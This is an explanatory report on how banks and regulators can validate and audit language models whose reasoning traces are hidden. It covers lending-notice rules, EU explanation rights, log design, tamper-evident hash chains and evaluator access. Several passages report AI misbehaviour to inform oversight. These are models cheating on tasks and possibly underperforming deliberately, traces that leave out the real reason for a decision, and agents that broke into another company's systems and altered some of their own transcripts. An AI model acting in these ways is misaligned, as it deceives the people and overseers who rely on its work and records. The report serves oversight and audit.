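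Under SS1/23, a bank that uses a vendor's model has to make sure the model has been validated as strictly as the bank's own, check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit its business, validate its own use of the product and monitor the results. A bank that buys access to a language model would find the first requirement difficult to meet because it needs evidence about the provider's internal testing. That evidence could be provided without any reasoning traces, and several hundred traces would not be a substitute for it.

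British firms say they know less about AI they did not build. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The survey attributed this limited understanding largely to third-party models. Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI. The guideline concerns listing a firm's models, rating their risk, and reviewing and monitoring them throughout their use. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, wrote in July that these firms had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. That is a harder task, and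 no bank could literally do it for a large language model, with or without the reasoning trace. A Canadian bank could apply the validation plan from the previous section and report what remains uncertain.

### Reasons for a refused loan

The law is stricter when a bank turns down a loan application. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If they refuse, lenders must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

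Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered and include every principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can consist of a few short phrases. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The earlier credit formula shows how a lender can choose them. It gave the refused applicant 500 points against a pass mark of 520. The commentary lets the lender compare each part of the score with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those averages are as follows.

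| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with employer | +40 | +50 | −10 |
| Missed payments | −50 | −20 | −30 |
| Credit in use | −90 | −110 | +20 |

The main reason for refusal is the missed payment, followed by the short time with the employer. The applicant lost the most points on credit use but did better on it than most people who just passed, so it isn't a reason under this method.

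A reasoning model provides no such table. Suppose it refuses the same applicant and its stated rationale cites high credit use. The bank reruns the application 20 times in each of four versions:

| Version of the application | Approved, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 |
| No missed payment | 17 |
| Credit use reduced from 45% to 20% | 3 |
| Ten years with the employer instead of four | 2 |

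The missed payment clearly mattered most, so a notice that repeated the model's rationale would have misled the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender must give accurate reasons even if its algorithm is complex or opaque. The circular was only guidance, but Regulation B itself requires lenders to give reasons.

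The bank's reruns can identify only the factors that someone thought to change. If the model refused the applicant because of something else, such as the wording of a cover letter, the notice would omit a principal reason and the bank wouldn't know. This is the best argument that hidden reasoning makes compliance impossible. A trace might reveal the missing factor, but it might also leave it out, as traces usually did with religion in the loan experiment. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider religion, so a bank that copied its reasons from such traces could send an inaccurate notice and overlook illegal discrimination.

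The bank therefore lacks a reliable way to identify the real reasons for a decision, and access to the trace would not provide one. A safer design uses the language model only to extract figures from payslips and bank statements, and has a readable formula make the decision, so that the reasons come from the formula. The bank still has to check the figures, because a misread figure could produce a precise but false reason.

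### Explanations in the European Union

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer's credit was too weak according to the agency's automated assessment.

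The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. By the same logic, a bank could not comply by sending the customer a raw 3,000-token trace, even if the trace were perfectly faithful.

The court suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which a bank can do from outside the model. For the applicant with the credit formula, the bank could write that the loan would have gone through without the missed payment, or with credit use of 35% or less, since 600 + 40 − 50 − 70 = 520. Credit use is worth mentioning because the applicant can change it, even though it wasn't a principal reason under the US method. For a language model, the bank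 would find these thresholds by counterfactual testing, using enough reruns to separate a real effect from chance.

The agency had argued that the details were a trade secret, but the court did not accept this as decisive. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This could be difficult for a bank if the secret belongs to its model provider, because the bank cannot hand over reasoning it never received.

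The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank's decision may still be covered if a person approves whatever the model recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The alert model in the example would probably not be high-risk, because it reviews business accounts and the credit category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A consumer loan model would be high-risk.

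The Act's "provider" is whoever develops the high-risk system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds a loan system on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model could therefore be both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the article requires | What a missing trace changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor it | Little. The article concerns events and does not mention a model's reasoning |
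| 13 | Provider of the system | Deployers can interpret the output, with instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output | The provider needs other ways to help deployers interpret the output, such as test results |
| 19 | Provider of the system | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Nothing, if the trace was never in the logs |
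| 26 | Deployer | It follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Overseers have to work from the file, the output and tests |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, it gives a person seriously affected by a decision a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The bank has to establish those elements in some other way |

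The duties in Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so it too may have little practical effect before then.

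Article 86 comes closest to a right to the model's reasons, but its wording is narrower. For a refused loan, "the main elements of the decision" could be the missed payment, the income figure and a loan officer's confirmation of the refusal. A bank has to be able to defend these as true, which again requires tests rather than a copy of the trace. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so many borrowers will rely on the data protection rules instead.

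It is less clear whether the logs required under Articles 12 and 19 must include reasoning traces. If a bank's own system produces a readable trace and stores it with other events, the trace could become part of the logs the bank must keep. What such a log should contain depends partly on technical standards.

### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images.

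The FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. A language model that recommends a drug could show the patient's relevant test results and the applicable passage of a treatment guideline, which a doctor can check without seeing a reasoning trace. A trace might make the recommendation look better supported even if it omitted the real reason for it.

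If the software doesn't qualify for the exemption, the developer can still sell it as a medical device if it satisfies the FDA that the software is safe and effective for its intended use. The agency has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. Many contain neural networks that produce no written reasoning. The FDA has therefore long accepted models whose reasoning nobody can read, provided there is evidence of how well they perform.

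Hidden reasoning may increase a developer's liability when a patient is harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. That evidence might include any of the model's reasoning about the patient that the developer had stored.

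Even if the developer had kept nothing, a court would still have to presume a defect if the product's technical complexity made one excessively difficult to prove and the patient showed that a defect was likely. The directive does not cover a refused loan because it applies to injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not to purely financial harm.

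## What should a reasoning record contain?

Courts, examiners and validators can work only with what somebody kept, so a bank has to decide what to store about each decision before the alert model handles its first live case. Because no standard prescribes a full reasoning record for language models, the bank has to base the record's contents on what its validators need to do.

### Fields for five tasks

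| Task | Typical question | Fields the validator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge the method | Does the model rely too much on old decisions? | Instructions, input, retrieved documents, raw trace or summary, stated rationale, output |
| Find the cause of an error | Was last year's total wrong in the bank's system, or did the model misread it? | Input, tool calls and their results, raw trace, output |
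| Reproduce a decision | Would the model close this alert again? | Exact model version, settings, instructions, input, documents, tool results, output |
| Detect change | Does the model close more alerts than it did during validation? | Date, model version, settings, number of reasoning tokens, tool calls, output, human action |
| Answer the person affected | Why did the bank refuse the loan? | Input, output, human action, results of counterfactual tests |

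A trace helps a bank challenge the method and find the cause of an error. The other tasks depend on fields that the bank can collect even if the provider shows no reasoning.

The bank should record the model's version as well as its product name, because the provider may change the model behind the name. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for hiring software, and one item is whether the company logs each request to an outside model, the output and the version. The bank should also record every setting, including those left at the default. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that the default for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, differs between providers and can change over time.

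The bank should store the input as the model received it, because the customer's file will have changed by next year and a link would lead to the new version. When a long task outgrows the space available for the conversation, the software around the model often replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, which can leave out an instruction. Suppose the bank had told the model never to close an alert merely because an analyst closed an earlier one. If the software dropped that instruction halfway through a case and the model then closed an alert for that reason, a validator with only the original instructions would blame the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which rules each shortened version kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full text.

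A record of human action needs more than a ticked box marked "reviewed". OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance, asks for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome in one of its security standards, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

### A record for the restaurant alert

The record below and the bank are both invented. The example assumes a hosted model whose provider supplies summaries of its reasoning. It also assumes that the bank runs each alert through the model three times, as the validation plan requires.

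| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Alert 31877, run 1 of 3, with links to the other two runs |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Model | Exact version that the provider returned with the answer |
| Settings | Reasoning effort: medium. Summary: requested. Temperature: the model doesn't accept one |
| Instructions | Version 7, full text in the document store |
| Input | Nine cash deposits in three weeks, total $84,600, full file in the document store |
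| Tool calls and results | Customer profile: restaurant, account opened 2019. Transactions, past 13 months: 212 rows. Earlier alerts: one, closed in March |
| Raw trace | None. The provider withholds it |
| Reasoning summary | "Compared the cash deposits with the customer's business type, last year's activity and earlier alerts, and found them broadly consistent." |
| Reasoning tokens | 84 |
| Stated rationale | "The deposits are in line with a restaurant's trade and with its seasonal pattern." |
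| Output | Close, as in the other two runs |
| Human action | None. The case system closed the alert, and the review sample did not include it |
| Tests on this alert | None |

A bank with an open-weight model could fill in the raw-trace row. A bank that forgot to request summaries would leave both that row and the summary row empty. This difference affects only some questions.

| Question | With the raw trace | With the summary only | With neither |
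|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model retrieve the March alert? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it read last year's deposits correctly? | Yes. It wrote 71,000, which the bank can check against the transactions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did it notice that the file had no card takings? | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did it cite the March decision as a reason? | Yes | Only as "earlier alerts" | Unknown |
| Did the March decision change the recommendation? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
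| Did a person check the result? | No | No | No |

To find out whether the March decision changed the recommendation, the validator has to run a deletion test and enter the result under "tests on this alert".

A blank row doesn't show why a trace is missing, so the bank should always enter the reason. Five entries would cover most cases: the provider withheld it, the model wrote none, the bank didn't store it, a vendor holds it, or the summary came back empty. The bank should never enter the model's stated rationale in place of a trace. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts a system as recording reasoning only if it explicitly exposes some reasoning, not just prompts, responses or actions.

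The token count helps check these entries. If a bank runs its own model and the count is 1,024 but the stored trace has only 84 tokens, some of the text is missing. The count also helps detect change, if someone monitors it. If the average falls from 3,000 tokens to 600 after an update while the alerts stay much the same, findings from the old traces may no longer hold. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked. The full study, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, recommends that developers track and report such shifts. A deployer can do some of this itself with two columns in its own database.

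### Protecting records from alteration

People need records most when something has gone wrong, which is also when the team running the system may be tempted to change them. Ordinary logs offer little protection against tampering. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most AI agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code called a digest, and the same text always gives the same digest. In a chain, each new digest depends on the new record and on the digest before it:

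Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

H is the hash function, Lᵢ is the digest after record i, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. In a toy version, "close" is 3, "escalate" is 5, and the starting digest is 10. The software gets each new digest by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the record's number, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Suppose the restaurant turns out to be laundering money, and somebody changes its record from "close" to "escalate".

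| Alert | Original record | Digest | Altered record | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Close | 73 | Close | 73 |
| Restaurant | Close | 29 | Escalate | 31 |
| Third | Escalate | 14 | Escalate | 28 |
| Fourth | Close | 4 | Close | 5 |

The change alters every later digest, even though the third and fourth records are unchanged. Real hash functions have so many possible digests that, in practice, nobody can find a false record with the same digest as the original.

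The culprit could still recalculate the whole chain and present the version ending in 5. Somebody else needs to hold the original final digest, 4, to detect this. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots that language models control, periodically signs the latest digest or stores it with a separate trusted service. If the alert team sent its latest digest to the bank's auditors every night, it could rewrite at most one day's records undetected.

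The protection needs little storage or computing time because the chain can hold digests of large documents instead of the documents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system where the protection added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If the bank runs 50,000 alerts three times each, with ten events per run, that comes to 768 megabytes and 72 seconds of computing a year.

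### Finding records that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects the records in it, but it can't reveal a record that the software never wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

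The bank should therefore check the alert model's records against records that the alert team doesn't write. The monitoring software numbers every alert it raises, and the provider's invoice covers every call. If the software raised 50,000 alerts and the bank has model records for 49,940, 60 records are missing. The bank should also look for model records that have no matching alert, because they may mean that someone used the system for something else.

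Zhao distinguishes disproving a claim from supporting it. Suppose the bank claims that an investigator reviews every alert above $100,000. A single alert above that amount that the model closed without an investigator's review disproves the claim, provided the log of investigators' reviews is complete. To support the claim, the bank has to account for every alert above $100,000. If it lost an hour of records when it moved its storage, the verdict for that hour is "undecidable", and the bank should report the loss as a separate failure.

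Zhao also wants the approval to come from a system the agent doesn't control. If the alert model's own software writes "approved by J. Smith", that shows only that the software logged a confirmation under that name. An entry the case-management system creates when the investigator signs in is better evidence, although neither shows what the investigator understood.

### Linking the steps

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* stresses that records of AI agents have to cover a chain of decisions and actions, rather than a single output. This is harder when several agents share the work. For example, one might collect transactions, another assess the customer and a third recommend an action. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log then contains the complete decision.

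Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proposes a fix that takes little effort: record with every step the case's identifier, the step's position in the sequence, and the identifier of the step whose output it used. With those three entries, a validator could trace a wrong deposit total back from the recommendation to the look-up that produced it. When steps run at different companies, Mahale asks the companies to use a common identifier and document who holds which part of the record. A bank can't arrange this alone, so its contract with the vendor should require it.

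### Choosing which records to read

The bank can store all 50,000 records a year, but its validators can read only some of them. They should decide in advance how to select records, include a random sample, and note in each selected record why they chose it. Otherwise they can't use their findings to estimate how often a problem occurs across all the records.

Suppose 2,000 of a quarter's 12,500 alerts involve an earlier closed alert. The validators read 200 of these and 100 of the other 10,500, and find the model leaning on an old decision or making a similar error in 30 of the first group and one of the second. They have found faults in 31 of 300 records, or 10.3%. But they deliberately oversampled the riskier group. The estimate for the whole quarter is

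(2,000 × 0.15 + 10,500 × 0.01) / 12,500 = 3.2%

If the validators hadn't recorded why they selected each case, they might have reported three times the true rate. The figure for the second group is also unreliable because it is based on a single fault.

### Why rerunning a case often fails

Even with a complete record, a validator who sends the same file to the same model may get a different answer, because models sample tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, since the software then always picks the most probable token, but many reasoning models don't allow it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which had language models sit a graduate economics exam, found that OpenAI rejects a request for zero temperature when a customer sends it directly. When the request went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, it appeared to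 succeed, but the model used its default sampling. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that the setting causes no error and has no effect. A record that lists "temperature: 0" may therefore be false even if the bank sent that value.

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even when they run at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch affects the order of the additions. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. The outputs first diverged at the 103rd token. With software that calculates the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched.

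These small differences are more likely to change a long trace than a short one. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently. A trace of 84 tokens would then change in fewer than 1% of reruns, but one of 3,000 tokens would change in about 26%, and everything after the first different token might change too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of chip and also concluded that it is smaller for models with shorter answers.

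A bank that runs its own model can reproduce past outputs more reliably than one that uses a hosted model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model repeats its output exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. The bank has to keep the same hardware and software, however, because a different graphics chip or software version can change the result. With a hosted model, the provider may update something without notice, and once it retires the version, the bank can't rerun the case.

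The bank's own data also change. If the validator reruns the restaurant alert after a police inquiry, the look-up may return that inquiry, which the model didn't see in the original run, so the rerun should use the stored tool results. It must also block any tool that acts on the outside world, so that a test doesn't file a second report or freeze an account. Mahale suggests labelling each tool in advance as safe or unsafe to rerun.

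Because a model's output often can't be reproduced exactly, *Causal Agent Replay* stores the original and reports how often reruns match it. If 17 of 20 reruns close the restaurant alert, the validator can report 85% agreement.

Reruns can also mislead a validator about which step mattered. Mahale shows this with a chain of four steps, each with two possible results. The second step is a look-up, and the fourth copies its result nine times out of ten. These two steps determine the outcome equally, and the first and third have no effect. If a validator changes the first step and lets the system redo everything after it, the look-up may come out differently by chance, which can change the outcome too. On average, changing the first step appears to have exactly the same effect as changing the look-up.

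Mahale's remedy is to rerun the later steps with the same random draws as in the original, which reduces the apparent effect of the useless steps to zero. But in about one run in ten, it also wrongly reduces the look-up's effect to zero. To use the method, the developer must have recorded how the system generated each random draw. Mahale points out that this record takes no extra work at the design stage but is impossible to add afterwards. Customers of a hosted model don't control those draws. Mahale has not yet tried the specification on a live system.

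### What logging standards specify

The main international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24970, is unfinished. It had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Zhao cites an ISO record that put it at stage 50.20, the final approval stage, from 28 August. DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a final draft in mid-November on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

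The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment lists eight kinds of content a log can include: time-stamped events, snapshots of the system's state, inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages, surrounding conditions and annotations. Reasoning traces are not on the list, though a bank could store one in an entry. The draft's firm requirements are more general. Logging must let people trace connections between events where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The documentation must explain and justify which events the system logs. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, doesn't mention reasoning. It lists the information logs must capture: error details, how the system handled each error, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

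A European companion standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It takes technical content from ISO/IEC 24970 and connects that content to the EU's AI Act. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the restaurant alert, the model version, the instructions and the size of the deposits might be enough, so the bank could meet the definition without learning that the model had relied on a decision from March.

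Mahale finds that the AI Act's provisions on records never use the word "reasoning" and set no minimum log content for credit scoring. The European Commission's request for a logging standard doesn't fill the gap, since its 32-word specification refers back to the Act. *Agentic process evidence* notes that ISO/IEC 42001, a published standard on managing AI, doesn't specify a log of an agent's session either.

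A bank that followed these texts would record times, identifiers, errors and the inputs and outputs it judged relevant to risk. The restaurant's record has several other rows because the validator needs them: the reasoning text, the token count, a stated rationale kept apart from the trace, the reason for a missing trace, and the results of tests on the individual alert. An examiner could call a record without them weak, but could not cite a breach of any of these standards.

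### What it costs to keep traces

Privacy loss is the hardest drawback to reduce. A trace repeats the customer's data and may add guesses about the customer that appear nowhere else in the bank's files. "Looks like structuring" is an accusation of a crime, and the model may write it about thousands of innocent people a year. Ansari adds that monitoring each request to a model affects the privacy of its users, who in this case are the bank's investigators. Removing names offers limited protection, because nine deposits with exact amounts and dates can still identify the restaurant.

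How long the record is kept also matters. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years, a mismatch that Mahale criticises. Six months would be too short if the police identified the restaurant two years later. CEN's draft is more practical for irreversible harm, because it requires companies to keep logs until people can identify the harm and its source. The bank could keep closed alerts for five years, as it must for the reports it files, but data protection law may require it to justify holding innocent customers' records for that long. One compromise is to keep the inputs, outputs and tool calls for every alert, but keep traces only for a random sample and for every alert on which the three runs disagreed. The bank would then lack the traces for most of the mistakes it discovers late.

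The bank may also have to produce anything it keeps if there is a lawsuit or an investigation. It should set deletion dates before any dispute begins and apply them to every record, since missing records for one embarrassing case would look worse than the trace itself. The bank should restrict access to the trace more tightly than to the rest of the customer's file, because a branch employee who could read "Looks like structuring" might accidentally warn the customer.

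Hash chains don't keep anything secret. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and retaining only the evidence that an investigation would need. The text of traces takes up little storage, even for three runs of each alert. Storing the probability of every possible token at every step, which Mahale includes for the most precise kind of replay, takes far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per probability, a 3,000-token trace would need 1.2 gigabytes, and a year of traces, with one run per alert, would need about 60 terabytes. Mahale expects companies to negotiate this requirement down and accepts that attribution would still be possible without it, though less precise.

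The remaining risk is that people may believe the trace. Five years from now, nobody at the bank will remember the restaurant, and a fluent paragraph in the file will look like the reason for the decision even if it was not. The bank can reduce this risk by labelling the field "text the model generated before its answer, not verified as the reason" and placing the test results beside it. If the bank hasn't run any tests, it can enter "none" there, which should stop staff from copying the trace into a letter about a refused loan.

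## How could validators get access to reasoning that providers withhold?

In the restaurant's record, the entry for the raw trace is "None. The provider withholds it." The provider's computers did generate the trace, so the bank can try to negotiate some form of access while the provider still stores it. The bank can also avoid the problem by running an open-weight model itself.

| Arrangement | Does it exist? | What the validator learns | What the provider risks | Whom the validator must trust |
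|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces released by contract | For some evaluators. Not a standard offer to customers | The full text for every alert | A leak, or a rival training on the traces | The provider, to send the real traces |
| Reading in a secure room | For a few investigations. As a service to banks, a proposal | The full text for a sample | Little, because readers take no copies | The provider, to show complete traces |
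| Encrypted traces opened for an agreed audit | The encryption exists. The audit is a proposal | The full text for a few disputed alerts, long afterwards | Little until an audit | Whoever holds the key |
| Questions run by the provider | Providers publish results of their own tests. Answering a bank's questions is a proposal | Counts and perhaps excerpts | Little | The provider, to search well and report honestly |
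| An evaluator who reports to many deployers | For general risks from AI. For banks' uses, a proposal | The evaluator's verdict | A security breach at the evaluator | The evaluator's skill and independence |
| An open-weight model run in-house | Yes | The full text for every alert | Nothing new | The bank's own engineers |

### Raw traces under contract

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning traces under a nondisclosure agreement, and reviewed METR's account before publication. METR (2026) understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

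Reasoning traces can affect what an evaluator finds. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that read GPT-5's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Undetected cheating can make a test result meaningless. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

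A bank can ask a provider for access, though it has less to offer in return than a well-known evaluator does. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of its Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. A contract could limit access to named validators, forbid them to train models on the text and set a date for deleting it. The bank can partly check that the text is complete by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens on the bill.

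### Reading rooms and sealed traces

A provider that won't send copies of reasoning traces may still let people read them on its premises. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. They could not query the main model, so they could not change an input and see what happened.

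The agents had also researched how to edit their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale alterations. The bank's alert model can only look up records, so it probably couldn't alter its own transcripts. For an agent with wider access to computers, the provider should store traces where the agent can't access them.

For the alert model, one validator could read the 299 traces from the earlier worked example in about seven working days. The validator would also need the customers' files, because many errors show up only when someone compares a trace with the file. Taking those files to the provider's office would create a privacy problem for the bank, so it would be simpler for the provider to install a locked computer in the bank's building.

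Encryption would allow the bank to hold the traces without reading them:

1. The provider returns an encrypted trace with each recommendation, and the bank stores it.
2. An outside firm holds the key from the start.
3. The contract lists the events that justify opening a trace, such as a police inquiry into a customer whose alert the model closed.
4. After such an event, the firm decrypts the trace and an auditor reads it.

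The provider could not rewrite the model's reasoning after a scandal, because the bank would already have the encrypted text and the firm would have the key. Providers already return encrypted blocks, but designed them to carry reasoning from one call to the next. Using them as audit evidence would require the provider's cooperation as well as technology. Ansari found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI in use, but that these mechanisms are ready only if the company running the model cooperates.

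The contract should let the auditor open a random sample of other traces for comparison, because an auditor who sees only the failures could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose all ten traces from wrongly closed alerts mention an earlier closed alert. This wouldn't show that the earlier alerts led to the errors, since traces from correct decisions may mention them just as often.

### Asking the provider to count

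The provider could also keep the traces and answer questions about them. The bank might ask how many of last quarter's 12,500 traces give an analyst's earlier decision as a reason for closing an alert. The provider would run an AI reviewer over the traces and return the count.

The number means little without the reviewer's error rates. If the reviewer detects a share d of the traces that contain the fault and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true rate is

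true rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the provider reports that its reviewer flagged 1,250 traces, or 10%. The best reviewer in the physics study flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones. If the provider's reviewer had the same error rates, the true figure would be (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.73 − 0.04), or 8.7%. The average reviewer in that study flagged 62% of the faulty solutions and 35% of the sound ones, and would have flagged about 37% of the same traces. The bank could measure the error rates of the provider's reviewer by hand-marking several hundred traces from an open-weight model and asking the provider to run its reviewer on them.

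The closest existing practice is more general. OpenAI tests how well reviewers can monitor its models through their traces and publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. It has also released test data and code so that other developers can do the same. The results help a bank compare models, but they don't cover money-laundering alerts.

If the provider also returns excerpts, the bank should choose the cases at random by their identifiers, because the provider could otherwise pick the most sensible passages.

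### When someone else sees the evidence

A provider with thousands of business customers won't want a validator from each of them reading its traces. An independent evaluator could read them once and report to all the customers. Similarly, banks already read an accounting firm's report on a cloud company's security controls instead of inspecting the data centre themselves.

Several evaluators already work inside AI companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. These evaluators mainly assess dangers from the most advanced models, so a bank couldn't learn from their reports whether a model is fit to review alerts.

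METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example of what such a report can establish. It covers how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research rather than how a model reasons, but its readers are in the same position a bank would be in, because only the evaluator has seen the evidence.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when a finding depended significantly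 on redacted material.

A reader can conclude that a skilled outside team saw much more than the public did and reached this judgment. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. The reader can also examine the part of the argument that METR published. Scores on a combined benchmark had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

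The evaluator could also compare what Anthropic had written privately with what it had told the public. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator could do a similar check for a bank by comparing a provider's published statements about its traces with the provider's internal results.

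METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader can't tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusion. A reader also can't take the absence of a finding as reassurance. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

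The evaluator's independence is also hard to judge from outside. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. However, AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

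A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault visible in its traces, and an evaluator reports that it found none. If the evaluator would have reported such a fault 80% of the time, and never reports one that isn't there, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

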